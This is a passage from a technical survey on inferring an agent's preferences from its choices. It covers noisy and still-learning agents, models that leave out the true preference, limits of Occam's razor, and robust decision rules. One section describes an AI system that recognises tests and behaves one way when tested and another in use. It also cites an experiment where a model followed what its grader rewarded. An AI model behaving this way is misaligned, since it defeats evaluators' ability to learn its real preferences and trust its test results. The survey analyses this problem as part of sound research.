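| Soft-optimal, 1/λ = 8 | Loss at the 80th percentile | Fast, with few fluctuations |
| Soft-optimal, 1/λ = 0.7 | Average loss between the 70th and 80th percentiles | Slower, with clear swings |
| Right 90% of the time | Gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles | Fast, with fewer swings |
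| Right 60% of the time | Average of the worst 10% of losses | A preliminary answer after about 100 questions |

The true preference changed along with the noise level, so noise may not explain all the differences in speed. The result for the agent that was right 60% of the time is also less reliable than the others. Even if every question had separated the true candidate from all 18 rivals, a typical run would have given that candidate about 75% of the weight after 100 questions. In about one run in six, the candidate would have had less than 30%.

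### How noise can help

The frequency of a soft-optimal agent's mistakes reveals how much better one option is than another, which an exactly optimal agent's choices do not. How quickly the observer learns from this depends on the temperature. For the 3-step corridor, the table shows roughly how many choices an observer who knows the temperature needs to move from even odds to 99 to 1.

| Temperature λ | Choices needed if y = 2 | Choices needed if y = 3 |
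|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 106 | 1,245 |
| 0.25 | 12 | 24 |
| 1 | 96 | 102 |
| 5 | 2,250 | 2,255 |

The agent's choices distinguish the candidates best when the noise is moderate. With too little noise, the agent almost always walks, whichever candidate is correct, and with too much, it chooses almost at random.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, proved that in some choices between two actions, a noisy, soft-optimal policy identifies the true candidate on a list of any length, while an optimal policy rules out none. They also ran exact Bayesian updates on 64 candidate rewards in small random environments, using simulated agents with eight kinds of irrationality. With enough data, seven of the eight kinds were more informative than optimal behaviour at some intensity.

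In one driving simulation, a car that planned seven steps ahead merged between two others in much the same way under all four candidate rewards, so its behaviour revealed almost nothing about which reward it had. A car that planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on how much it valued speed. On average, its behaviour gave about as much information as a reliable answer that rules out half the candidates. This gain depends on the observer using the right model of the agent's irrationality.

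Uncertainty about outcomes can help in a similar way. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study people who make one-off yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts. The unknown preference is how the person weighs one kind of error against the other. For example, a doctor might treat a patient whenever the chance of disease exceeds some threshold. The more the doctor minds missed cases, the lower the threshold. If the candidate thresholds are 20% and 40%, they lead to different decisions only for patients whose chance of disease is between those values. If tests always left the doctor nearly certain, the doctor would make the same decisions under either candidate.

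Laidlaw and Russell found that preferences are easier to identify when decisions are more uncertain, and showed that uncertainty can make it possible to identify a person's exact preferences even if the person doesn't decide optimally. For a finite list of candidates, how often a case falls between two candidates' thresholds is important. If one patient in ten does, about one decision in ten will help the observer tell those candidates apart.

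### Agents that are still learning

Someone who has just joined a film service may try many genres before settling on thrillers. An observer who treats those early choices as evidence of settled preferences will count them against the true candidate. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses two kinds of learner.

The first is a no-regret learner, whose average loss per step, compared with always choosing the best action, shrinks to zero. The observer can learn the learner's best action, but in general nothing more. For example, an agent that always picks the first action is a no-regret learner whether that action is the only good one or all the actions are equally good.

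The second kind chooses soft-optimally according to its current estimates, which become more accurate over time. The observer can infer differences in reward from how often the agent has taken each action. In a one-step problem, if the agent has taken one action twice as often as another, the estimated difference is λ × log 2, or about 0.69λ. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if the agent's average error falls in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, the observer's average error does too, apart from a logarithmic factor. The bound gets worse when the agent rarely takes some actions.

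### When the observer sees only trajectories

An observer who sees a trajectory (the states the agent visits and the actions it takes there) rather than the whole policy can still apply Bayes' rule. For each candidate, the observer multiplies the probabilities that the candidate gives to those actions. The transition probabilities are the same for every candidate, so they cancel.

In the corridor with a side door, y is the reward at the far end and z is the reward behind the door. For a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 and equal starting weights, one run gives the following weights.

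| What the agent does | y = 2, z = 1 | y = 3, z = 1 | y = 2, z = 1.6 | y = 1.2, z = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the near reward | 27% | 20% | 24% | 29% |
| Walks in and takes the door | 21% | 15% | 33% | 31% |
| Walks in and goes on | 25% | 38% | 21% | 15% |

With regret weights, the observer likewise adds up regret only in the states the agent visited.

If part of the trajectory is missing, the observer adds up the probabilities of all the ways to fill the gap. For example, if the observer sees the agent walk in but not what it does at the door, the weights are 24%, 29%, 26% and 21%.

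The guarantee of Abdel Sadek and colleagues gives little weight to errors in states the agent has rarely visited, so even many runs from the same starting state may not distinguish candidates that differ only in those rarely visited states. When the observer can choose where the agent starts, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests picking the state from which a demonstration should most reduce uncertainty about the reward, or most improve a policy trained on the observer's conclusions.

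### Several demonstrators, none of them optimal

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where the observer has data from several people with different skills. It assumes that the observer knows an upper limit on each demonstrator's regret, and it keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within that limit. This avoids modelling the demonstrators' mistakes as random.

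A suboptimal demonstrator can separate candidates that an optimal one cannot. Suppose a demonstrator takes the near reward in the 3-step corridor, and the observer knows that this choice is at most 0.3 worse than the best one. The regret is 0.28 if y = 2 and 0.92 if y = 3, so the observer can rule out y = 3. An optimal demonstrator would walk in both cases, so the observer could not tell them apart.

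Each new demonstrator can only shorten the list of candidate rewards. Kim and colleagues proved that when the reward can be any function, a new demonstrator always rules out some rewards if it tries actions that no earlier demonstrator has tried and its regret limit is small enough. They also gave conditions under which the observer can recover the rewards that fit optimal behaviour without seeing a nearly optimal demonstrator.

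They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how much less the truly optimal policy earned under the inferred reward than the best policy for that reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. For a standard maximum-entropy method, which fits one reward to all the data by likelihood, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. That method tends to give high rewards to frequent actions, including mistakes that most demonstrators share.

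A second test used a small language model trained on arithmetic examples from up to five demonstrators, each limited to one of five tools. The model had to score a correct answer above an answer with a single mistake. It did so in 64% of cases with one demonstrator and 75% with five, while the maximum-entropy method averaged 32%.

The results depend on the regret limits. In the corridor, a limit of 1 would keep both candidates, while a limit of 0.2 would rule out y = 2 even if it were true. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking how well the inferred reward performs on separate data.

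## Checking whether the true preferences are in the set

The updating rules in the previous section give the candidates weights that always add up to 1, so a candidate can gain weight simply because the others predict the agent's behaviour even worse. An observer who ends up 99.9% sure of a candidate knows that it fits the behaviour better than the others on the list, but this is not evidence that it matches the agent's true preferences.

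Suppose the candidates in the 3-step corridor are y = 2 and y = 3, the true value of y is 5, and the agent is soft-optimal with a temperature of 1. The agent walks about 90% of the time, but it would walk 57% of the time if y were 2 and 72% if y were 3. If it walks in 90 of 100 choices, the odds in favour of y = 3 over y = 2 are more than 10 million to 1. Yet an agent with y = 3 would walk that often in fewer than one in 100,000 runs of 100 choices.

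### Where belief settles

The usual measure of how badly a candidate predicts is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

K = Σ_a P(a) log[P(a)/Q(a)],

where P(a) is the agent's real probability of choosing action a and Q(a) is the candidate's prediction. K is zero if the prediction is exactly right and positive otherwise. In the example, K is 0.10 for y = 3 and 0.27 for y = 2. The difference, about 0.16, is the average amount by which each choice raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of y = 3.

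*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) analyzes what happens to Bayesian belief when no candidate is true. In the version for a finite list, given in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), repeated independent observations concentrate belief on the candidate or candidates with the smallest K. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a similar result for much larger families. Counterexamples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) show that extra conditions are necessary for such families.

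If several candidates tie for the smallest K, belief may never settle, as in an example Berk gave. This also happens in the corridor if the true y is about 2.49, because y = 2 and y = 3 then predict the agent's choices equally badly. The odds between them drift by chance, and the drift gets larger over time. After 1,000 choices, the observer has a nearly two-in-three chance of being at least 99% sure of one of them, and chance determines which one.

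### Simulations with the true preference left out

Cheng et al. and Liu et al. both tested their methods on agents whose preferences were not on the list. In one simulation, Cheng et al. used the grid of 21 CVaR levels described earlier, which did not include the agent's true level of 0.24. When the observer designed the questions, its belief wavered at first and then settled on what they call the closest candidate, but with random questions it did not settle. They suggest this is a reason to prefer the average-power rule when the list may be wrong. In other simulations of this kind, they report that the observer found the closest candidate and concluded that it must be the agent's true preference.

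The level 0.24 is midway between the grid points 0.22 and 0.26, so two candidates are equally close in level. The questions can distinguish between them. Suppose option 1 is a loss of 0.5 with probability 0.5, and option 2 is a loss of 1 with probability q.

| q | k = 0.22 | k = 0.24 (true) | k = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.115 | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 2 |
| 0.125 | Option 1 | Option 1 | Option 2 |

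An observer who keeps asking the question with q = 0.115 will come to favour 0.26, but with q = 0.125 the observer will come to favour 0.22. The question of this form that best distinguishes the two neighbours has q = 0.12. The true agent is exactly indifferent there, so the result depends on how the agent breaks the tie.

*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) analyses learners whose own actions affect the data they see. Such a learner's belief concentrates on the models that predict best given the mix of actions it has taken. For an observer who designs the questions, the closest candidate is therefore the one that best predicts the agent's responses to the questions asked.

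Liu and colleagues ran four tests with agents that made mistakes.

| True preference: minimise | Candidate on which belief settled |
|---|---|
| Average loss between the 60th and 90th percentiles | Average loss between the 70th and 90th percentiles |
| Average of the worst 5% of losses | Average of the worst 10% |
| Gap between the 60th and 40th percentiles | Gap between the 70th and 30th |
| A mixture that includes the 80th percentile and the average of the worst 20% | The same mixture with the 70th percentile and the worst 30% |

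In each case, belief in the false candidate approached 1, usually after fairly few questions. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust, since the candidates resemble the true preferences. But the final belief looks the same as when the true preference is on the list, so it doesn't warn the observer that the true preference is missing.

### When a near miss does harm

Liu and colleagues measure the distance between two risk attitudes by the largest gap between their H functions, which give the total weight on the worst outcomes. In the first test, three candidates are equally close to the true risk attitude by this measure. The table compares their ratings of a 5% chance of losing 100.

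| Risk attitude | Distance from the truth | Risk of a 5% chance of losing 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average between the 60th and 90th percentiles (true) | 0 | 0 |
| Average between the 70th and 90th | 1/3 | 0 |
| Average between the 70th and 80th | 1/3 | 0 |
| CVaR at level 0.3 | 1/3 | 16.7 |

The agent and two of the candidates ignore the worst tenth of outcomes, but CVaR gives those outcomes full weight. Although CVaR is no further from the agent's true preferences than the other candidates are, it would be a poor substitute for those preferences in decisions about rare disasters.

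A better definition of closeness depends on how the observer will use the result. Cheng and colleagues define misspecification error as the difference between the true risk and the candidate's estimate for the loss that the observer wants to evaluate. For the loss in the table, the error is zero for two candidates and 16.7 for CVaR. Updating on the agent's answers finds the candidate that best predicts those answers rather than minimising this error, so the questions should resemble the decisions that the observer will later make for the agent.

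The second test shows how getting the preferences slightly wrong can do harm. Suppose an adviser must choose between a certain loss of 60 and a 5% chance of losing 100 for a client who cares about the worst 5% of outcomes. The client counts the gamble as a loss of 100, so prefers the certain loss of 60. An adviser who believes that the client cares about the worst 10% counts the gamble as a loss of 50 and takes it, leaving the client worse off by 40 on the client's scale.

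In this test and the one with percentile gaps, the winning candidate was at the end of the range of listed levels. When that happens, the true level may lie outside the range, so the observer should extend the range and repeat the analysis. If the winner is in the middle of the range and the true level lies between grid points, the bound on the loss from coarse grid spacing applies, provided the assumed link from preferences to behaviour is correct.

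### Why behaviour cannot settle both preferences and rationality

The assumed link between preferences and policies is harder to check than the list of candidates. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. Without assumptions about the planner, the observer therefore can't rule out any reward function.

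Even two candidates can be impossible to tell apart. Suppose one maximises R, and the other has reward −R and minimises that reward. In the corridor with a far reward of 2, their options have the following values.

| Corridor length | Maximiser of R: near / walk | Minimiser of −R: near / walk | Choice of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 1 / 1.28 | −1 / −1.28 | Walk |
| 5 steps | 1 / 0.82 | −1 / −0.82 | Near reward |

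An agent that maximises R and one that minimises −R make the same choices in every environment, even if they make random mistakes, as long as they make them equally often. The observer's starting weights for these two candidates will therefore never change. Yet a helper who maximised −R for an agent that wanted R would choose the worst available outcome.

Other environments separated y = 2 from y = 3, but they can't separate these two candidates. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat this as a third kind of ambiguity, in addition to the two Amin and Singh described.

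Preferring simpler explanations does little to rule out the minimiser, however contrived it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Turning the maximiser into the minimiser takes only two minus signs, so their programs are about equally long. Two other explanations have programs only slightly longer than the policy's own. In one, the agent cares about nothing and follows its policy blindly. In the other, it gets a reward of 1 for whatever it was seen to do and never looks ahead.

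A reasonable account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are. For example, psychologists found that people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number. A full account would have to predict how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer several arguments that reasonable accounts are more complex, but they present the claim as a conjecture.

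They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time doesn't solve the problem, nor does requiring only the reward or only the planner to be simple. Requiring the reward and the planner to be about equally complex would exclude the blind and short-sighted explanations, but not the minimiser, whose reward and planner are about as complex as the maximiser's.

A finite list makes some of these explanations easier to reject. In the 3-step corridor, the short-sighted agent gets its reward for walking, so it would also walk the 5-step corridor, where an agent with y = 2 takes the near reward. The blind-agent explanation can't predict the policy in a new environment until someone has seen that policy. Of the explanations above, only the minimiser predicts correctly every time.

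The observer can leave the minimiser off the list, as every method described so far does. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of choice a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about the agent's reward or rationality that the observer can't learn from behaviour alone. Some are hard to doubt. If the observer knows that the agent is better off warm than freezing, any reward that ranks freezing above being warm is wrong. That fact alone rules out −R if R ranks the two correctly.

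It is harder to say which of a person's ordinary choices are mistakes. Someone who buys a gym membership and never uses it may lack willpower, or may like having the option. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which judgments about rationality differed between cultures and individuals, and people's stated values changed with the order of the questions. They see promise in a method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit an agent with systematic biases, but that starting point is an assumption about rationality.

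Looking inside the agent might also help. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and these rewards are exact opposites. Her cards suggest that she will win, but Bob's confident manner suggests that he will. If Alice were a computer program, the observer could check which of these it uses to estimate her chance of winning. Calling makes sense as a way to win money if the program uses the cards, and as a way to flatter Bob if it uses his manner. This check works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest. With a real person, the observer could watch her play when she knows Bob's hand, but interpreting that choice also requires assumptions about her rationality.

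An observer can't validate a decision model from behaviour alone. Inference can still be useful when there are good outside reasons for the model, such as knowledge of how the agent was built. But the conclusion can't be more certain than those reasons, however close to 1 the leading candidate's weight is.

### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

The observer may have roughly the right decision model but get a detail wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors three common models tolerate. One of these is the Boltzmann-rational model. It resembles the soft-optimal model, except that the agent evaluates each action as if it would act optimally afterwards, with no bonus for later randomness.

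| Model the observer assumes | Errors that still give the right best policies | Errors that still give the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong temperature |
| Soft-optimal | A wrong temperature, and others that are hard to describe simply | A wrong temperature |

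These results let the reward be any function, and they guarantee the right ranking only in the environment where the observer watched the agent. A wrong temperature can therefore cause errors if the observer uses the inferred reward elsewhere. For example, as explained earlier, an observer who assumes a temperature of 1 when it is really 3.3 will mistake y = 3 for y = 2 in the 3-step corridor. The inferred reward gives the right ranking there, because walking is better whether y is 2 or 3, but it gives the wrong ranking in the 5-step corridor.

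None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this result to any model in which potential shaping and redistribution leave the policy unchanged, which includes most models in use.

The 2022 results don't distinguish small errors in the inferred reward from large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, added a measure of the distance between two rewards. Comparing reward values directly is misleading, because 0.001R and −0.001R are almost equal but describe opposite preferences, while R and 1,000R describe the same ones. Skalse and Abate therefore remove the effects of shaping, redistribution and scale before measuring the distance, which ranges from 0 to 1. They proved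 that even a tiny error in the discount factor can put the inferred reward about 0.5 from the true one, which makes the two almost unrelated.

In the earlier example with states A and B, a shaped reward gave the wrong policy once g fell from 0.8 to 0.5. With stronger shaping, a much smaller change in g gives the wrong policy. Setting f(A) = 0 and f(B) = 200 gives rewards of 0 for staying in A, −160 for switching to B, 41 for staying in B and 201 for switching to A. The best policy is still to go to B and stay there when g = 0.8, but it is to go to A and stay there when g = 0.79. An observer who assumed 0.79 would therefore reject the shaped reward even if it were the true one.

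This failure requires a candidate with very large rewards that almost cancel out, and many finite lists contain no such candidate. Skalse and Abate note that their negative results may not hold when the possible rewards are restricted. In the 5-step corridor, for example, if the true discount factor is 0.8, assuming any value between 0.76 and 0.84 gives the right answer for y = 2 and y = 3. The observer can check any list the same way by re-solving each environment with slightly different discount factors and transition probabilities.

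A similar check covers other small errors in the decision model. Skalse and Abate proved that a model is robust to small changes in the agent's policy exactly when rewards that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No continuous model has this property if the reward can be any function of a given size, but one can have it if the candidates form a finite list. In the 3-step corridor, soft-optimal agents with y = 2 and y = 3 differ by 14.5 percentage points in how often they walk. An error that shifts the true agent's probability of walking by less than 7 points will therefore leave it closer to the right candidate's probability than to the other's.

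### Agents that behave differently when tested

Combining evidence from several environments requires assuming that the same preferences govern the agent in all of them. An AI system that recognises a test can break this assumption by behaving one way during tests and another way in use.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a construction that can represent such an agent. They make two copies of every state, labelled 0 and 1. The label never changes and affects only the agent's behaviour. They use it to model people whose choices someone else has overridden, for example through manipulative advertising. The label could also record whether the agent believes it is in a test.

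Suppose an agent walks the 5-step corridor when it recognises a test and takes the near reward otherwise. An observer who sees only recognised tests will conclude that y = 3, and more of these tests will only reinforce that conclusion. Adding a candidate for this kind of agent to the list doesn't help, because it predicts the same behaviour as y = 3 in every test the agent recognises. To tell the two candidates apart, the observer needs either evidence from real use or a test the agent doesn't recognise.

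An agent that doesn't always recognize tests may reveal its true preferences to the observer. If it fails to recognize one test in ten, it will take the near reward in about a tenth of tests, and the chance of seeing no such choice in 44 tests is below 1%. But if the observer already expects mistakes in a tenth of choices, these will look like ordinary noise.

In a 2026 experiment by Højmark and colleagues, a late version of o3 usually kept or broke its promise depending on what it had learned the grader rewarded. The experiment didn't measure whether models recognise tests, but a model that follows its grader this closely may well act differently when it believes nobody is grading it.

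### Three checks

If an agent is exactly optimal, the simplest sign that its true preferences are missing from the set is that the observations rule out every candidate. In the corridor with a side door, none of the four candidates in the earlier table makes it optimal to take the near reward when starting at the entrance but go on when starting at the door. An agent that does both either has preferences outside the set, such as y = 1.2 and z = 0.5, or has made a mistake.

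Some observations rule out every value of y, including those not on the list. If an agent walks a 5-step corridor but refuses a 4-step one, no value of y can explain it, because the same reward is worth more when it is closer. Adding more values of y would not help, and the observer should look for an error in the decision model, such as an unnoticed reward for walking. Checking for an empty list is useful only if the environments can rule out every candidate. The 3-step corridor alone could never rule out both y = 1.2 and y = 3, because one of them fits whatever the agent does.

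The observer can also set some environments aside, choose a candidate using the rest, and see how well that candidate predicts the agent's behaviour in the ones left out. The held-out environments should resemble those in which the observer will use the result. In the earlier example with the wrong temperature, the observer concluded from the 3-step corridor that y = 2, and would expect the agent to walk the 5-step one about 45% of the time. The real agent, with y = 3 and a temperature of 3.3, would walk it about 52% of the time, so detecting the error would take several hundred choices. For a 10-step corridor, the prediction is 32% and the real figure is 45%, so about 100 choices would usually be enough. Testing on held-out environments can't detect the minimiser of −R, or an agent that recognises all of them as tests.

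The last check is whether the best candidate fits well enough in absolute terms. Suppose the observer expects the agent to follow its preference 90% of the time, and the best candidate matches 62 of 100 choices. The true candidate should match about 90, give or take 3, and would match 62 or fewer about once in ten trillion runs. The observer should therefore reject the best candidate, and with it either the whole list or the assumed error rate. This holds even if the runner-up matches only 55 choices, in which case Bayes' rule gives odds of almost 5 million to 1 in favour of the best candidate over the runner-up.

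Adding a candidate that chooses at random is a convenient way to build this check into the updating. With two options per question, the random candidate gives every choice a probability of one half. If the best of the other candidates matched 62 of 100 choices, the random candidate would lead it by more than 50 billion to 1. The random candidate takes the lead whenever the best match rate falls below about 73%, so the check detects large failures but misses mild ones.

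A poor fit may also mean that the list is right but the agent is less reliable than the observer assumed. Asking some questions twice can help distinguish these explanations. An agent that follows its preference 62% of the time and otherwise errs at random will give the same answer twice only about 53% of the time. An agent that is 90% reliable but whose preference is missing from the list will repeat its answer about 82% of the time. The repeats should be far enough apart that the agent doesn't remember its first answer.

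Liu and colleagues suggest that swings in the observer's belief show how rational the agent is, but similar swings can occur when the true preferences are missing from the set. Their cautious learning rate also weakens the absolute check, because it corresponds to an agent that may follow its preference only 55% of the time. By that standard, 62 matches out of 100 are no cause for concern. The observer therefore needs a separate estimate of the agent's reliability, for example from questions with obvious right answers.

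## Acting when several candidates remain

A list that passes these checks may still contain several candidates that fit everything the observer has seen. An observer acting on the agent's behalf may not need to choose between them. If only y = 2 and y = 3 remain, walking a 3-step corridor is the right choice under both. The right choice for a 5-step corridor depends on which candidate is correct, so in that case the observer has to learn more or find a compromise.

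### Checking whether the difference matters

The test uses the target environment, where the observer will act. As before, the observer marks each remaining candidate's best actions in every state. If every state has an action marked for all the candidates, a policy that uses only those actions is optimal whichever candidate is true. The observer can therefore act well without identifying the true candidate, which would require that the candidates share no optimal policies.

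Comparing the candidates in pairs is not enough to show that some action is best for all of them. Suppose the best actions are 1 and 2 for one candidate, 2 and 3 for another, and 1 and 3 for a third. Each pair shares a best action, but no action is best for all three.

It is also not enough for the candidates to agree in the environment where the observer watched the agent. In the example with states A and B, the rewards r and r′ lead to the same choices when switching always works but to opposite choices when it works one time in four. If r is true and the observer follows r′ in the second case, an agent that starts in A gets a total of 0 instead of 2.5, and one that starts in B gets 2.5 instead of 5.

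Skalse and colleagues treat data as sufficient only if all the remaining rewards lead to the same choice. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* relaxes this by requiring only that some choice lose no more than a tolerable amount under every remaining reward. In one of its examples, three actions are worth 1, 0 and 0 under one candidate and 1 − Δ, 1 and 0 under the other. If Δ = 0.1, taking action 1 loses at most 0.1, so the observer can often ignore the disagreement. The best mixture takes action 1 about 91% of the time and action 2 otherwise, and loses at most 0.091 on average. The paper mistakenly suggests that mixing the two equally is better than always taking action 1, but the equal mixture loses 0.5 on average if the first candidate is true.

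### Three ways to act

When no action is nearly optimal for every candidate, the observer can maximise expected value, minimise worst-case regret, or ask for another observation. Suppose candidates A and B remain and there are three actions.

| Action | Value to A | Value to B | Regret if A is true | Regret if B is true | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
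| 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

If A has probability p, the expected values of actions 1, 2 and 3 are 10p, 10(1 − p) and 6 + p. Action 3 is the best choice when p is between about 36% and 67%. It is not the best choice under either candidate alone, so an observer who treated the likelier candidate as certain would never choose action 3.

Minimising the worst regret also selects action 3, but for any value of p. This is useful when the observer has little confidence in the probabilities, for instance because the agent's error rate is unknown. The drawback is that a very unlikely candidate can determine the choice. If A is 99% likely, action 3 has an expected value of 6.99, compared with 9.9 for action 1. Randomising can reduce the worst regret slightly. An observer who takes action 3 ten times in eleven and action 2 otherwise has an expected regret of about 3.6 under either candidate.

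Asking is worthwhile if the answer could change the action and the resulting gain would outweigh the drawbacks of asking. At p = 50%, acting now has an expected value of 6.5 and acting with certainty would have an expected value of 10, so no observation can add more than 3.5. An answer that is right 90% of the time raises the expected value to 9, a gain of 2.5. An answer that is right 60% of the time adds nothing by itself, because the observer would choose action 3 after either reply. Two such independent answers together add about 0.22, because they sometimes agree and move p outside the range where action 3 is best.

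### When averaging is legitimate

The first two rules depend on the scale of each candidate's rewards, which is arbitrary. Multiplying B's values by 10 leaves its preferences unchanged, but at even odds action 2 is now worth 50, compared with 33.5 for action 3 and 5 for action 1. The worst regrets for actions 1, 2 and 3 become 100, 10 and 40, so minimising regret also selects action 2. Adding a constant to all of one candidate's values changes neither rule's choice.

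The observer therefore needs a common unit before averaging or comparing regrets. Money can provide one if an extra euro is worth the same under every candidate. So can a known reward that the agent trades off against the unknown one. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a problem in which a person's total reward in each task is an unknown reward θ, the same in all tasks, plus a known reward for that task. Two versions of θ then lead to the same choices in every task only if they differ by a constant. Scale matters here because doubling θ doubles how much task reward the person would give up for it.

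A soft-optimal agent's temperature can serve as the unit if it is known and the same under every candidate. Rescaling every reward to run from 0 to 1 also makes averaging possible, but it assumes that the gap between the best and worst states matters equally under each candidate. Without such a known reward, an exactly optimal agent's behaviour can't confirm that assumption.

With a common unit, averaging the rewards is the same as minimising expected regret, provided that all the candidates maximise expected reward with the same discount factor. Let w_i be the probability of candidate i, V_i* the best value achievable under it, and V_i(π) the value of policy π. The expected regret is

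Σ w_i [V_i* − V_i(π)] = Σ w_i V_i* − Σ w_i V_i(π).

The first sum on the right is the same for every policy. The second sum is the value of π under the average reward, because value is linear in reward, so the policy with the highest value under the average reward has the lowest expected regret. If the candidates differ in their discount factors or attitudes to risk, the observer has to evaluate each policy separately under each candidate and then average the results.

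### Guarding against the worst case

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* develops the worst-case rule for rewards that can be any function with values between 0 and 1. For each possible choice, the observer finds the largest loss under any reward that fits the data, then picks the choice with the smallest such loss. The paper calls that smallest loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the intended use. If it is too large, no choice is safe and the observer needs more data.

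The paper's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in value that fit the data and returns their midpoint, so the error is at most half the range. With a finite list of candidates, the observer can calculate the difference for each one. In the 5-step corridor, walking is worth 0.18 less than the near reward if y = 2 and 0.23 more if y = 3. The estimate is the midpoint, 0.02, with an error of at most 0.20.

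For the general problem, Lazzati and Metelli proved that, with high probability, Rob-ReL's error exceeds the uninformativeness by at most a chosen margin. The data and computation Rob-ReL needs grow polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof requires some reward to satisfy every condition with some slack. This excludes demonstrators the observer assumes are exactly optimal, since no reward can make a policy better than optimal.

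A small experiment tested the Rob-ReL algorithm on a simulated person, Alice, who values passing a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm received six pieces of feedback and had to estimate how much more she valued always steering right than always steering left. The true difference was 0.39, but the feedback was consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL's estimate was 0.2, with a maximum error of 0.82. Choosing an arbitrary reward that fitted the feedback could have given an error of 1.64. The feedback was too weak to establish even which policy Alice preferred, as the wide error bound shows.

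### The centroid of the rewards that fit

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider the worst-case rule potentially too conservative. They plan instead with the centroid, which is the average of all the rewards that fit the demonstrations.

That set is unbounded, because multiplying a reward that fits by any positive number gives another reward that fits. The average therefore exists only if the observer restricts the set. A common restriction is to treat all rewards with entries between −1 and 1 as equally likely, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this can favour some policies before the observer has seen any data. A finite list can have the same bias. If the candidates in the 3-step corridor are the integers y = 1 to 10, equal weights give a 90% chance that the agent walks.

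Lazzati and Metelli restrict the rewards differently, so that every policy starts with the same weight. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the observer knows. An observer with good reason to think all ten values of y are equally likely should expect the agent to walk.

This restriction gives simple formulas. For an exactly optimal agent with k actions, the centroid assigns 1 to the demonstrated action in each visited state, 0 to the other actions there, and 1/k to every action in unvisited states. Recovering the centroid exactly takes few demonstrations. For example, if the agent visits 20 states and has at least a 10% chance of reaching each one in any given demonstration, 60 demonstrations are enough for 95% confidence.

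For a soft-optimal agent, the centroid is the logarithm of the agent's policy, apart from scale. This is the short-sighted reward described earlier.

The method may therefore do little more than repeat old behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli proved that, without added constraints, if an exactly optimal, deterministic agent visits every state, the centroid yields the agent's old policy in every new environment, whatever its transitions. In their simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, the new environment reversed the direction of every move, yet the resulting policies still tended to repeat the demonstrated actions.

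A finite list of candidates can lead to better choices because it contains information about how behaviour should change. If y = 2 and y = 3 are equally likely, their average is 2.5. Walking is then worth 1.02 in a 5-step corridor and 0.82 in a 6-step one, so on average it is worthwhile only in the shorter corridor.

### Transferring a reward to new dynamics

Villin and colleagues study how to choose environments so that the inferred reward yields good policies in other environments. They assume a soft-optimal agent with a known temperature and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The observer first watches the agent in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

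They proved that after this first phase, the loss from using the inferred reward in any of the available environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects the length of the first phase but not this rate. For a new environment, the bound has an extra term that more demonstrations can't reduce. This term covers the parts of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the available ones. The equivalent problem arises on a finite list when two candidates agree in every available environment but not in the new one.

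In one test, Villin and colleagues inferred a reward from 100 demonstrations in a varied set of ten environments, then measured the largest loss across 1,000 new environments.

| How the observer chose environments | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| Most informative, without the first phase | 0.126 |
| Most informative, after the first phase | 0.136 |
| Rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 0.165 |
| Each in turn | 0.196 |
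| One fixed environment | 0.244 |

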